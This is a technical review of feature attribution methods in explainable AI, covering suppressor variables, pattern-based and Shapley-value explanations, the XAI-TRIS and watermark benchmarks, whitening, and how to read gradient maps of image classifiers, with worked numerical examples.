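Removal tests measure how much worse the model does without a feature. *Pixel flipping* deletes the feature, which for a linear model means setting its weight to zero. *Permutation importance* shuffles the feature's values among the examples. Deleting feature 2 raises the mean squared error by 0.512, and shuffling it raises the error by twice as much. Shuffling does more damage because it leaves the noise in feature 1 and adds unrelated noise from another example. After shuffling, the classifier gets 19% of the examples wrong, more than if it had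 never used feature 2.

Three methods give feature 2 exactly zero. Its pattern entry is proportional to its covariance with the output, which is 0.506 − 1.012·0.5 = 0. For feature 1 the covariance is 1.8 − 0.512 = 1.288, which equals the output's variance, so the pattern is (1, 0). Wilming and colleagues' printed value for feature 1 leaves out the variance between the classes and would be 0.288 on this scale, but this error does not affect the zero for feature 2. *FIRM*, the feature importance ranking measure, calculates the expected output for each value of a feature and takes the standard deviation of the result. For feature 2 the expected output is always zero, so the standard deviation is also zero. PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by its pattern entry, so it also gives feature 2 zero.

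In the table, k is c·s1/s2 = 1.012, and f is the output, 1.006. The scores measure different things, so only comparisons within a row make sense.

| Method | Formula for feature 2 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −k | 1 | −1.01 |
| LIME (up to a common factor) | −k | 1 | −1.01 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline zero | −k·x2 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| SHAP, marginal | −k·x2 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
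| SHAP, conditional | (k/2)·(E[x2 given x1] − x2) | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Counterfactual (change needed) | k·f/(1 + k²) | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Permutation importance | 2·c²·s1² | 3.02 | 1.02 |
| Pixel flipping | c²·s1² | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| Pattern | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| FIRM | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |
| PatternAttribution | 0 | 1.01 | 0 |

Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to these methods' use of the correlations in the data. That can't be the whole reason, because conditional SHAP uses the correlations too. The three successful methods all relate the output to feature 2 on its own. Conditional SHAP also considers feature 2 after feature 1 is known, when the suppressor is informative.

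The same thing happens when Shapley values divide R², the share of the target's variance that a regression accounts for. The best linear fit has an R² of 0.56 with feature 1 alone, zero with feature 2 alone and 0.78 with both. Feature 2 therefore gets half of the increase from 0.56 to 0.78, or 0.11. Wilming and colleagues also consider a shortcut that keeps the weights of the full model and adds up each weight times the feature's correlation with the class. This gives feature 2 zero because its correlation is zero. Martin and Haufe caution that this result holds only for the example and the approximation used there.

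The removal tests are especially worrying because researchers also use them to evaluate other explanation methods. Deleting feature 2 quadruples the number of errors, so an explanation that gives feature 2 a score of zero would do worse in such a test, while one that gives it a large score would look "faithful".

### The same problem with 64 pixels

Before these formulas existed, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* compared the methods experimentally. Its images are 8 × 8 pixels and have the same layout as Haufe and colleagues' simulated brain recordings, with the signal in the two left corners and the distractor in the two upper corners. The signal makes up between 0 and 8% of each image, and the rest is divided equally between distractor and noise.

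At each of five signal strengths, the experiment used 100 datasets of 1,000 images each, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. The classifiers were a logistic regression and, for the methods that need a network, a single-layer neural network. Both were near-perfect at the highest signal strength and no better than chance on new images without a signal.

The correct answer was the set of signal pixels, those whose values depend on the class. The main metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets a larger absolute attribution score than a randomly chosen other pixel, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second metric, PREC90, is the share of signal pixels among those scoring above a threshold, which is set so that at least 90% of non-signal pixels fall below it. PREC90 puts little penalty on missing some signal pixels, since a model need not use all of them.

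| Methods | Result with a signal present |
|---|---|
| Pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Best on both scores, close to perfect at the highest signal strength |
| Correlation of each pixel with the output | Next best, but more variable |
| SHAP (conditional), LRP, deep Taylor decomposition | Moderate |
| LIME, permutation importance and a close variant of it | AUROC levels off at about 0.6 |
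| Anchors (looks for a few features that fix the prediction) | Poor |

Permutation importance and LRP even assigned much less importance to the lower left corner, which contains only signal, than to the upper right corner, which contains only distractor. In a harder version with signal only in the upper left, PREC90 fell significantly for the methods that suppressors affect. Without any clean signal, the classifiers had to rely more on the upper right corner to remove the distractor.

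The benchmark shows clearly that many methods highlight suppressors, but the pattern's near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look. A pixel counts as important in the benchmark if it varies with the class, and the pattern measures how each pixel varies with the classifier's prediction of the class. If the classifier is accurate, the pattern will therefore score well given enough images.

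PatternNet and PatternAttribution have a further advantage in this benchmark because the correct answer is the same for every image. The benchmark also scored maps for single images, and these two methods' maps closely matched their averages over all images but barely resembled the image being explained. This is unavoidable for a linear model, because both methods multiply a fixed map by the output. Their scores would be lower if the object's position changed between images.

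### Is credit to a suppressor a mistake?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues treat such credit as a false positive. They define the *statistical association property*, which a method has if every feature it gives a non-zero score is statistically associated with the target. They argue that people rely on this property whenever they use explanations to check a model against expert knowledge, look for new scientific relationships or decide what to change in the world.

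Suppose a disease affects blood pressure. Age also affects blood pressure, but it doesn't affect the risk of the disease. A good model corrects the blood pressure reading for age. If an explanation highlights age, a doctor may conclude that age is a risk factor, or may know that it isn't and wrongly reject the model.

The opposing view is that an explanation should show the suppressor because the model uses it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) discuss the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values. They report that Janzing and colleagues, and Sundararajan and Najmi, criticized the conditional version for crediting features that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed a *dummy* axiom, under which a feature that never changes the model's output must get zero attribution.

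Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The marginal Shapley value of body mass index was zero because the model did not use it, but the conditional value was nonzero because body mass index correlates with the other features. Conditional values can be useful for checking whether a model indirectly uses a sensitive feature that somebody has excluded. Marginal values have a different weakness, since computing them involves evaluating the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in reality.

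They conclude that the choice depends on the application. In their first experiment, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and each applicant could set the highest-ranked features to their average values. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one. This was almost guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average in a logistic regression changes the log odds by exactly its marginal Shapley value, so no other ranking could have done better at each step.

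The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. A regression with an L1 penalty tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional Shapley values spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. Adding a ridge penalty to the regression also spread the credit, even with marginal Shapley values.

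Neither experiment tests what happens to suppressors. In the gene experiment, the redundant features all carry relevant information, and no gene has to cancel a disturbance in another. In the two-feature classifier, marginal SHAP gives the suppressor 0.51 and conditional SHAP gives it 0.24. An attribution can therefore be "true to the data" in Chen and colleagues' sense and still be nonzero for a feature unrelated to the target, so conditional SHAP does not satisfy Haufe and colleagues' requirement. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as a source of controversy.

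Much of the disagreement disappears once the user's question is precise.

| Question | What answers it | Answer for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output change if somebody edits this value and no other? | Gradient, marginal SHAP | Yes, by −1.01 per unit |
| Does the model get worse if this input fails? | Removal tests | Yes, errors rise from 3% to 13% or 19% |
| Is this input associated with the class? | Covariance with the class, or the pattern of an accurate linear model | No |
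| Would changing this quantity in the world change the class? | Knowledge of cause and effect | No |

An engineer who wants to know which sensors the system can do without needs to answer the second question. A pattern would be dangerous here because it assigns zero to feature 2, which could suggest that the sensor is dispensable. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to find unused features, and the benchmark paper acknowledges that influence on the output can matter for debugging. Chen and colleagues go further and argue that being true to the model is the best choice for most applications of explainable AI, because the aim is to explain the model.

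But people seldom ask about the model alone. A rejected borrower wants to know what to change, and the marginal explanation correctly predicts how changing a feature will affect the bank's score. That change would not necessarily make the borrower more likely to repay. If one of the features is a suppressor, changing it may affect the score without affecting repayment.

Haufe and colleagues discuss fairness using a hiring model that gives a non-zero weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting a relationship between the attribute and job performance, or it may be removing the attribute's influence from other inputs. If feature 2 of the two-feature classifier is the protected attribute, the full model's output is independent of it. Deleting the attribute leaves x1 as the output, which has a correlation of 0.53 with the attribute. But the full model gives different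 scores to two people with the same x1 if their attributes differ. A regulator has to decide whether the problem is the correlation or the different scores before any attribution method can help.

The statistical association property is also limited, because it only separates features that have no association with the class from features that have some. If feature 2 contained a tiny trace of the class, it would count as associated and any score for it would be acceptable, even though almost all of its weight would still serve to cancel noise. Wilming and colleagues admit they don't know what the correct value would be in that case.

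### Keeping the context but removing the collider effect

Evaluating features one at a time gives the suppressor no credit, but it can miss features that are informative only in combination. Martin and Haufe's *cc-Shapley* (causal context Shapley) is meant to account for these combinations without crediting suppressors. It divides the prediction of the target itself among the features, rather than the output of a particular trained model.

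Ordinary Shapley values for the target Y compare its expected value with and without knowledge of a feature, given that some other features S are already known. In the two-feature problem, x1 is a collider, and the suppressor's credit comes from the cases in which x1 is already known. Martin and Haufe replace the knowledge of S with an intervention:

E[Y given X_j, do(S)] − E[Y given do(S)]

Here do(S) means setting the features in S to chosen values, which cuts them off from their usual causes. If we set x1 by hand, it no longer reflects the class or the noise, so it can't connect the two. cc-Shapley then averages these differences over all sets S, with the usual Shapley weights. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets an attribution of zero if the causal graph implies that it is independent of the target.

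Chen and colleagues also use the word "interventional" and the do notation for marginal SHAP, but their intervention changes the model's inputs, whereas the intervention in cc-Shapley changes the process that produces the data.

For the input (0.5, −0.5), the expected class is 0.555 given x1 alone, 0 given x2 alone and 0.998 given both, so the ordinary Shapley values for the target are 0.776 for feature 1 and 0.222 for feature 2. If feature 2 influences feature 1 directly, cc-Shapley leaves feature 1 at 0.776 and sets feature 2 to zero. Noise cancellation still raises feature 1's score, because that score includes the case where x2 is known. The scores no longer add up to 0.998, and Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their method does not preserve this property in general.

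The score of feature 1 also depends on a causal assumption that cannot be checked from these data. In the heartbeat example, neither sensor influences the other, and a third quantity affects both. If the correlated noise in the two-feature problem arises in this way, setting x2 by hand gives no information about the noise in x1, and the score of feature 1 falls to 0.555, while feature 2 still gets zero. Martin and Haufe assume that there are no such hidden common causes.

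In the breakfast example, cc-Shapley gives carbohydrate intake no importance for diabetes, whereas ordinary Shapley values give a large breakfast a negative score. A second simulated example is more troubling because the misjudged feature, body mass index, is a real risk factor. The model predicts diabetes from body mass index, blood glucose and average blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values make a high body mass index look protective because the two blood measurements are colliders. Among people with the same blood sugar, a high body mass index partly accounts for the reading, so diabetes is a less likely cause. cc-Shapley gives a high body mass index a positive score.

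Martin and Haufe also tested cc-Shapley on real measurements of eight proteins with a known causal graph, using seven to predict the eighth. For the protein PKC, ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while cc-Shapley kept the slightly positive relationship that PKC has with the target on its own. Nobody knows the correct scores for these data, so this agreement supports cc-Shapley only indirectly.

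Most other causal versions of Shapley values do not solve the problem, because they were designed for features that cause the target. When Martin and Haufe applied *do-Shapley* to the breakfast example, both blood glucose and carbohydrates scored zero, since neither causes diabetes. Those scores are right for finding a treatment but useless for diagnosis, where glucose is the most informative measurement available. *Causal Shapley values*, which explain the model's output instead of the target, again gave carbohydrates a negative score.

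Martin and Haufe found one exception, the *asymmetric Shapley values* of Frye and colleagues, after modifying them to explain the target instead of the model's output. These values consider only orders in which causes become known before their effects. Carbohydrate intake therefore becomes known before glucose, when it carries no information about diabetes, so it gets zero, while glucose gets credit. But the modified version is inconsistent in other cases. It gives credit to a feature that influences the target only through a second feature, but none to a feature that the target influences only through a second feature. cc-Shapley gives credit in both cases because it always includes the comparison in which no other feature is known.

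cc-Shapley is expensive in its exact form. It needs two fitted models for every feature and every set of other features, and the number of sets doubles with each feature added. It also requires the causal graph, which analysts rarely know. For images there is a more basic obstacle, because a causal graph assumes that each variable means the same thing in every example. A pixel may show part of a dog in one photograph and part of the sky in the next.

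## Non-linear image tasks with known relevant pixels

The Haufe transform measures how each input covaries with a model's output. When a model combines its inputs non-linearly, covariance can miss very important inputs.

Let x1 and x2 each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and let the target be their product, y = x1·x2. This is a version of the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, in which the answer depends on whether two inputs agree. Learning that x1 = 1 says nothing about y, because x2 could still be either value. Each input is therefore independent of the target, although the two together determine it. For a model that computes the product perfectly,

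cov(x1, y) = average of x1·x1·x2 = average of x2 = 0

and the same holds for x2. The pattern is (0, 0), as if the model used neither input. The gradient of the product is (x2, x1), which is never zero, so here the gradient is the better guide.

The example also shows a problem with the rule that only inputs associated with the target should receive credit. If the rule is applied to one input at a time, any score for x1 or x2 counts as a false positive. Both inputs resemble suppressors, since each is independent of the target and improves prediction, but neither cancels a disturbance. A fair test of explanations for non-linear models therefore needs a broader definition of a relevant input.

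### The XAI-TRIS benchmark

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, count a feature as important if it is associated with the target or if they built the association into the data. Their images contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, in a T or an L form. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels, and in most of the tasks it is a weighted sum:

image = α·shape + (1 − α)·background

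Each of the four tasks has 40,000 images. The last column of the table follows from how the images are generated, assuming the backgrounds average zero.

| Task | Class 0 | Class 1 | Covariance of a shape pixel with the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | T near the top left | L near the bottom right | Non-zero |
| Multiplicative | Same T, but it scales the background down | Same L, but it scales the background down | Zero |
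| XOR | T and L both added, or both subtracted | One added, the other subtracted | Zero |
| Moving shapes | T at a random place and angle | L at a random place and angle | Close to zero |

In the multiplicative task, the class changes how much a pixel varies but not its average. The XOR task is the product example with shapes instead of numbers. Each shape pixel on its own has the same distribution in both classes, so Clark and colleagues' list of important pixels for XOR doesn't agree with an earlier definition based on each feature's dependence on the target, though they write that it does. The list is still sensible, since the shapes contain all the information about the class.

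The backgrounds are independent noise, smoothed noise and greyscale photographs. Smoothing makes nearby pixels vary together, so a pixel just outside a shape contains information about the background under the shape. A classifier can use that pixel to subtract some of the background, which makes the pixel a suppressor. The accuracies in the linear task suggest that classifiers do this. They were about 90% with independent noise at α = 0.03 and nearly 100% with smoothed noise, even though the signal was weaker (α = 0.02).

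Clark and colleagues trained a logistic regression (for the linear task only), a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and chose α so that average accuracy reached at least 80%. They scored the maps of sixteen explanation methods mainly with two metrics. The *earth mover's distance* measures how far the importance in a map would have to move to cover exactly the important pixels. *Importance mass accuracy* is the share of total importance that lies on those pixels, so the rest directly measures false positives. A uniform map's importance mass accuracy equals the fraction of the image that the important pixels cover. This fraction is several times smaller for the moving shapes, which have thinner blocks, so scores are hard to compare between tasks.

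No method was best overall, and networks with similar accuracy often gave quite different maps. For moving shapes on a smoothed background, a Laplace filter beat nearly all of the methods. This filter marks abrupt changes in brightness and does not use the model. The shapes have fairly sharp outlines and the smoothed background has almost none, so edge detection works very well there, whatever the network has learned.

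PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task, generally less well on the non-linear ones, and best of all on XOR. Their success on XOR may seem surprising after the (0, 0) above, but they compute a pattern for each neuron. For inputs of ±1, a small network can compute the product as

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2) − 1

The first neuron's weighted sum, x1 + x2, covaries with both inputs, so its pattern is (0.5, 0.5) and the false zero disappears. (At the input (1, −1), both neurons output zero, so the map would be empty.) The fixed positions also help, because both shapes are in the same place in every XOR image and a method that has learned their average layout can do well without responding much to the individual image. The two methods did worse when the shapes moved.

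Most methods scored lower on smoothed backgrounds than on independent noise, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressors. The comparison is slightly confounded because α often changed as well. For moving shapes, α was 0.575 with independent noise and 0.375 with smoothed noise, so the shapes were also fainter on the smoothed backgrounds. In the XOR task, α was 0.1 for both backgrounds, which makes that comparison more convincing.

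### PatternLocal as an algorithm

Gjølbye and colleagues designed PatternLocal for problems like these, where the relevant inputs depend on the image. To explain a network's output for one image, it takes four steps:

1. Choose a simpler description h(x) of an image x. This can be the pixels themselves, a set of patches called superpixels, or a low-rank approximation.
2. Fit a linear surrogate with weights w to the network near the chosen image, for example with LIME, giving samples closer to the image more weight.
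3. Apply the surrogate to real training images, which gives an output ỹ = wᵀh(x) for each, and weight these images by their closeness to the chosen one.
4. Compute the pattern from the weighted data:

a = Cov(h(x), ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

The last step is the Haufe transform for one output, with local averages and a penalty λ. Gjølbye and colleagues use the surrogate's output instead of the true class because using the true class would produce an explanation of the task rather than the network.

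In the product example, the network is approximately x1 + x2 − 1 near the input (1, 1), so the surrogate's weights are (1, 1). With Gaussian weighting, the two inputs remain independent and have equal variance, and the local pattern is (0.5, 0.5). Near (1, −1), the pattern is (−0.5, 0.5). PatternLocal avoids the false zero because its linear approximation of the product is accurate near the chosen input.

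The method has four settings to tune: the widths of the neighbourhoods in steps 2 and 3 (each between 0.5 and 30), the shape of the weighting in step 3 (Gaussian or a curve that falls to zero at a finite distance), and λ (between 0.00001 and 100). With a ridge penalty, λ divides every entry in the map by the same number, so it can't change which pixels stand out. An L1 penalty can change this because it sets small entries to zero.

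Gjølbye and colleagues tried 200 combinations for each task and signal strength and kept the one whose maps came closest to the known answer on validation images. They tuned the competing methods the same way, except for the plain gradient, DeepLIFT, Guided Backprop and the edge filters, which had no settings to tune. Real data has no known answer to tune against, so a user would have to choose the neighbourhood widths some other way, and the wrong width can give the suppressor a score again.

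With the fully connected network, PatternLocal was significantly better than all the other methods on XOR and moving shapes, except that the edge filters were as good or better for moving shapes on a smoothed background. The other methods also included LIME, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, which uses gradients to approximate Shapley values.

The most direct evidence that PatternLocal deals with suppressors comes from an XOR experiment on 8 × 8 images. Gjølbye and colleagues held the signal weight α at 0.2 and gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. Every other method got worse as the share of smoothed noise grew, while PatternLocal stayed stable. Because α was fixed, this experiment avoids the problem with α in the original benchmark.

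The results on brain images were much less favorable. Gjølbye and colleagues used 7,500 magnetic resonance slices, each with three to five artificial lesions. A convolutional network had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. PatternLocal and LIME worked on superpixels. In the table, lower values are better, and "false positives" means the share of importance outside the lesions.

| Method | Distance, whole map | False positives, whole map | Distance, scores above 0.9 | False positives, scores above 0.9 |
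|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 90% | 0.158 | 55% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

Over the whole map, PatternLocal did slightly better than LIME and worse than the other methods. Gjølbye and colleagues consider it more realistic to count only the strongest scores, since people look at those. On that measure, PatternLocal had the smallest distance and cut false positives from LIME's 98% to 83%. Integrated Gradients had fewer false positives on average, but its results varied between slices with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. The claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods is therefore too strong for this dataset, though PatternLocal did improve on the LIME maps.

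PatternLocal needs representative training images near the one it explains, which may be scarce or private. The images must also be aligned, because a covariance at one pixel means little if that pixel shows different things in different images. Gjølbye and colleagues expect standardized medical scans to meet this requirement, but not ordinary photographs. Even in the aligned brain slices, the lesions were in different places in each image, which may be one reason for the weak results.

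### Whitening the inputs before training

If correlations between inputs cause the problem, an obvious remedy is to whiten the inputs, replacing them with uncorrelated linear mixtures of equal variance.

Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested five such transformations on an 8 × 8 version of XAI-TRIS with 10,000 images per task. They trained new classifiers on the transformed images and compared the maps from sixteen explanation methods with the known answers. Three of the transformations are closely related: sphering, symmetric orthogonalization and optimal signal preservation all keep each new feature close to an original pixel. *Cholesky whitening* works through the pixels in order, leaving the first one alone and making each later one uncorrelated with those before it. *Partial regression* predicts each pixel from all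 the others and keeps only the prediction error. (Strictly speaking, it isn't a whitening, because the errors can still be correlated.)

On average over all tasks and methods, the three related transformations raised the scores on smoothed backgrounds nearly to the level for independent noise. The other two helped less, and the improvement varied considerably with the explanation method and the classifier.

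Clark and colleagues also applied the transformations to the two-feature Gaussian problem, in which feature 2 is a pure suppressor. The ranking there was quite different, and only partial regression gave feature 2 a weight of zero. The table shows the calculation for noise variances of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.8.

| Transformation | New feature 2, up to scale | Its correlation with the class | Best weights, scaled to 1 at feature 1 |
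|---|---|---|---|
| None | x2 | 0 | (1, −0.8) |
| Sphering | x2 − 0.25·x1 | −0.30 | (1, −0.37) |
| Cholesky | x2 − 0.4·x1 | −0.49 | (1, −0.69) |
| Partial regression | x2 − 0.4·x1 | −0.49 | (1, 0) |

After any of these transformations, the new feature 2 is no longer a suppressor, because it contains some of feature 1 and therefore some of the signal. The weights that remain on it after sphering and Cholesky whitening are correct for the new features. They are misleading only if someone plots them at the position of the original feature 2.

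Partial regression succeeds because it replaces feature 1 with x1 − 0.8·x2, which is already the best classifier. This moves the subtraction from the classifier into the preprocessing. The gradient of the two steps together with respect to the original readings is still (1, −0.8), so the whole system depends on the suppressor as much as before.

If the covariance matrix of the data has an inverse, the best linear classifier gives zero weight to a feature's prediction error wherever the pattern is zero, however many features there are. Clark and colleagues state that this weight will not stay zero with more than two features. The prediction error for feature j equals entry j of Cov(x)⁻¹·x, divided by the jth diagonal entry of Cov(x)⁻¹. The best classifier is proportional to aᵀ·Cov(x)⁻¹·x, where a is the pattern, so its weight on the jth error is proportional to a_j times that diagonal entry.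 The poor results on the images probably have other causes. Three of the four tasks are non-linear, and heavy smoothing makes neighbouring pixels so similar that the inverse covariance is hard to estimate.

None of this helps with a network that somebody has already trained on ordinary images, since whitening has to come before training.

### Watermarks that say nothing about the class

Suppressors aren't the only reason for a misleading map. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether explanation methods highlight a region because it informs the task or because it is visually conspicuous. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark, and trained convolutional networks under three conditions:

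- *Confounded*: the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the class.
- *Balanced*: it was on half of each, so it was uninformative but might act as a suppressor where it overlapped an animal.
- *No watermark*: the networks never saw it during training.

The confounded networks clearly relied on the watermark. Their AUROC (the probability that the network ranks a random dog image above a random cat image) was 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on every kind of test image.

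Clark and colleagues then explained each test image with and without the watermark, using Deconvolution (DeConvNet), Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP. They divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent, under all three training conditions. In the confounded condition, the missing watermark should have mattered too, because the watermark was always in the same place and its absence indicated a cat as clearly as its presence indicated a dog.

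| Comparison | Share of variation in the ratio that it explains |
|---|---|
| Watermark present or absent in the test image | 45% to 67% |
| Confounded or balanced training | 2% to 3% |
| All three training conditions | 8% to 31% |

The highest ratios came from the networks trained without watermarks. These networks could not have learned to use the watermark as a clue or to subtract it, so neither informativeness nor suppression can explain their maps. However, their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had a watermark, so some of the credit may correctly reflect the watermark's disturbance of their output.

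A second experiment suggests a simpler cause. Clark and colleagues reversed the coding of brightness, making 1 black and 0 white, and trained the networks again. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about equally accurate, but the watermark now lowered the ratio with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, and with Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. These methods multiply a gradient by the pixel value or its distance from zero, or come close to doing so, and reversing the coding changes a bright watermark's multiplier from large to small. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the watermark extra importance, which suggests that they respond more to its edges.

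A similar study with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles changed the brightness of whole images. Again, most methods gave the lightness values more importance in brighter images, whatever the network had learned, but deconvolution reacted to the change only when brightness had been a clue during training.

The percentages depend on how strong the researchers made each effect. The watermark was up to 80% opaque, but its correlation with the class was a moderate 0.6, and the networks could also recognize the animals. A fainter watermark that identified the class perfectly might well have produced different percentages. Clark and colleagues tested one type of network with default settings and recommend separately varying how conspicuous and how informative the watermark is.

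Still, a highlighted region that is unrelated to the class isn't necessarily a suppressor, so removing credit to suppressors may not fix the map. The study included no pattern-based methods, so it doesn't show whether they would have highlighted the watermark. Benchmark scores are also harder to interpret, because shapes and lesions that stand out can give a method a good score for the wrong reason, as happened with the Laplace filter and the moving shapes. Fainter ones can lower a score even when no suppressor is involved.

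An earlier, widely cited study used LRP to find a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, where the watermark did predict the class. Clark and colleagues reproduced that kind of highlight, but they got nearly the same one when the watermark did not predict the class. The drop in AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark was no longer associated with the class instead exposed the shortcut in their confounded networks.

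## Gradient maps of deep image classifiers

A network built from linear steps and ReLUs is linear in pieces. For any given photograph, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as a change to the photograph doesn't switch a ReLU on or off, the network's score for a class is

f(x) = w·x + b

with fixed w and b. The gradient at that photograph is w. Other photographs switch on other ReLUs and have other weights, so the gradient map of a deep network shows the filter of one linear piece.

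The warning about linear weights therefore also applies to deep networks. A pixel can have a large value in the gradient map without containing information about the class, because a network can use that pixel to subtract noise from other pixels.

How often trained image classifiers cancel disturbances by subtraction is a matter of conjecture. The formula for the best linear weights applies to a single filter fitted to all the data. Training a deep network fits all its linear pieces jointly, and a piece may contain one training photograph or none, so no theorem guarantees that w is the best filter for photographs near x. Kindermans and colleagues support the conjecture with their ρ results on VGG-16 and with the intuitive argument that later layers respond less and less to irrelevant changes, and that cancelling a disturbance is one way to stop responding to it. But a network can also become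 insensitive to a change without subtraction, through max-pooling or a ReLU whose output stays at zero.

### A mug in changing light

Suppose a classifier has to tell pale mugs from dark ones. In every photograph the mug covers 400 pixels, and 25 pixels in a corner show an empty patch of grey wall. The lighting adds the same amount L to both areas. (Real lighting multiplies brightness, which amounts to adding on a logarithmic scale.)

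mug pixels = y + L
corner pixels = L

Here y is 1 for a pale mug and −1 for a dark one, and the two are equally common. L is independent of y, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The rest of the picture is unrelated clutter.

The average brightness of the mug minus that of the corner is exactly y, so a classifier that computes this difference is never wrong. Its gradient is 1/400 at each mug pixel and −1/25 at each corner pixel. The gradient map is therefore 16 times larger in magnitude at the corner, which shows only bare wall, than at the mug.

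| Pixels available | Errors |
|---|---|
| Mug and corner | 0% |
| Mug only, with the corner set to its average brightness | 31% |
| Corner only | 50% |

The corner alone predicts the class no better than chance, even though masking it greatly reduces the classifier's accuracy and so seems to confirm the gradient map.

Now let d be the difference between the two averages, and let a small network output

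ReLU(d + 0.5) − ReLU(d − 0.5)

This rises from 0 to 1 as d goes from −0.5 to 0.5 and is flat on either side. Since d is always 1 or −1, every photograph falls on a flat part. The network uses both areas to classify every mug correctly, but all its gradient maps are blank.

### What a reader may conclude from the map

| In the map | Safe conclusion | Unsafe conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong value | Slightly changing this pixel alone changes the score | The pixel contains information about the class |
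| Positive value | Brightening this pixel alone raises the score | The pixel is usually brighter in this class |
| Negative value | Brightening this pixel alone lowers the score | The pixel is usually darker in this class |
| Blank area | Slightly changing one pixel here leaves the score almost unchanged | The network doesn't use the area, or the area contains no information |

The gradient can have the opposite sign from what a reader expects. If pale mugs reflect some light onto the wall, the corner might record y/2 + L, and so be brighter when the mug is pale. The best classifier still subtracts the corner, so the gradient there is negative.

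Blank areas can mislead even when the network isn't on a flat part of its function. If the empty wall covered 10,000 pixels instead of 25, each wall pixel would have 1/25 the weight of a mug pixel. The wall would look almost blank, although its total weight would still equal the mug's. An area can also be blank because the network gets the same information from elsewhere in the image.

The map also depends on which output the analyst differentiates. Most classifiers turn class scores into probabilities by comparing them with each other, so adding the same quantity to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But if that quantity depends on the pixels, adding it changes the gradient of every score. According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that a standard classifier's gradients can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its loss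 or accuracy. Differentiating the difference between two class scores is safer because it removes any quantity that both share.

### Why noise and attacks should change the map

Two common ways to make a network robust are adding random noise to the training images and *adversarial training*, which uses images that an attacker has altered, within a small limit, to cause mistakes. The gradient maps of robust networks tend to look much more like the object in the picture than those of ordinary networks.

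As in the two-sensor example, independent noise in the inputs weakens cancellation and turns a linear classifier's weights towards the signal. Suppose every pixel in the mug example gets independent noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging over the corner reduces the variance of this noise to σ²/25. The lighting has variance 4, so the best weight for the corner's average, relative to the mug's, is −4/(4 + σ²/25).

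| σ | Weight of the corner's average | Strength of a corner pixel relative to a mug pixel | Errors on noise-free photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 16 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.99 | 15.8 | 0% |
| 10 | −0.5 | 8 | 16% |
| 30 | −0.1 | 1.6 | 29% |

The weights turn towards the signal very slowly as pixel noise increases. Even at σ = 1, where the noise in each pixel is as strong as the signal, the noise has almost no effect on the map. Pixel noise averages out over an area, but the lighting affects the whole area, so subtracting the lighting still helps. By the time the corner fades from the map, the classifier has lost most of its advantage over one that uses only the mug.

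Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε. The worst attack on a linear classifier shifts its score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 for the mug alone, and subtracting the corner raises it to 2. If ε is below 0.5, the attack shifts the score by less than 1, so the classifier that subtracts the corner still makes no mistakes. If ε is slightly above 0.5, the attack fools that classifier on every photograph, and the linear classifier with the fewest errors under attack ignores the corner. At ε = 0.6, the classifier that ignores the corner has an error rate of 42% under attack. The corner therefore stays in the map at full strength until ε reaches 0.5 and then disappears.

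Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, analysed a variant of adversarial training for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In the limit where the dataset and network grow and the attacks shrink, training selects from the most accurate classifiers one that minimizes a combination of the average sum of absolute gradient values and a measure of the network's complexity. For a linear classifier, this amounts to penalizing the sum of the absolute weights plus a multiple of the weight vector's length, which favours sparse weights.

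However, this selection rule puts accuracy first. A classifier must use the corner to reach the highest possible accuracy on the mugs, so the rule would not remove the corner from the map. The theorem helps explain why the maps are sparse, but a sparse filter can still differ from the pattern.

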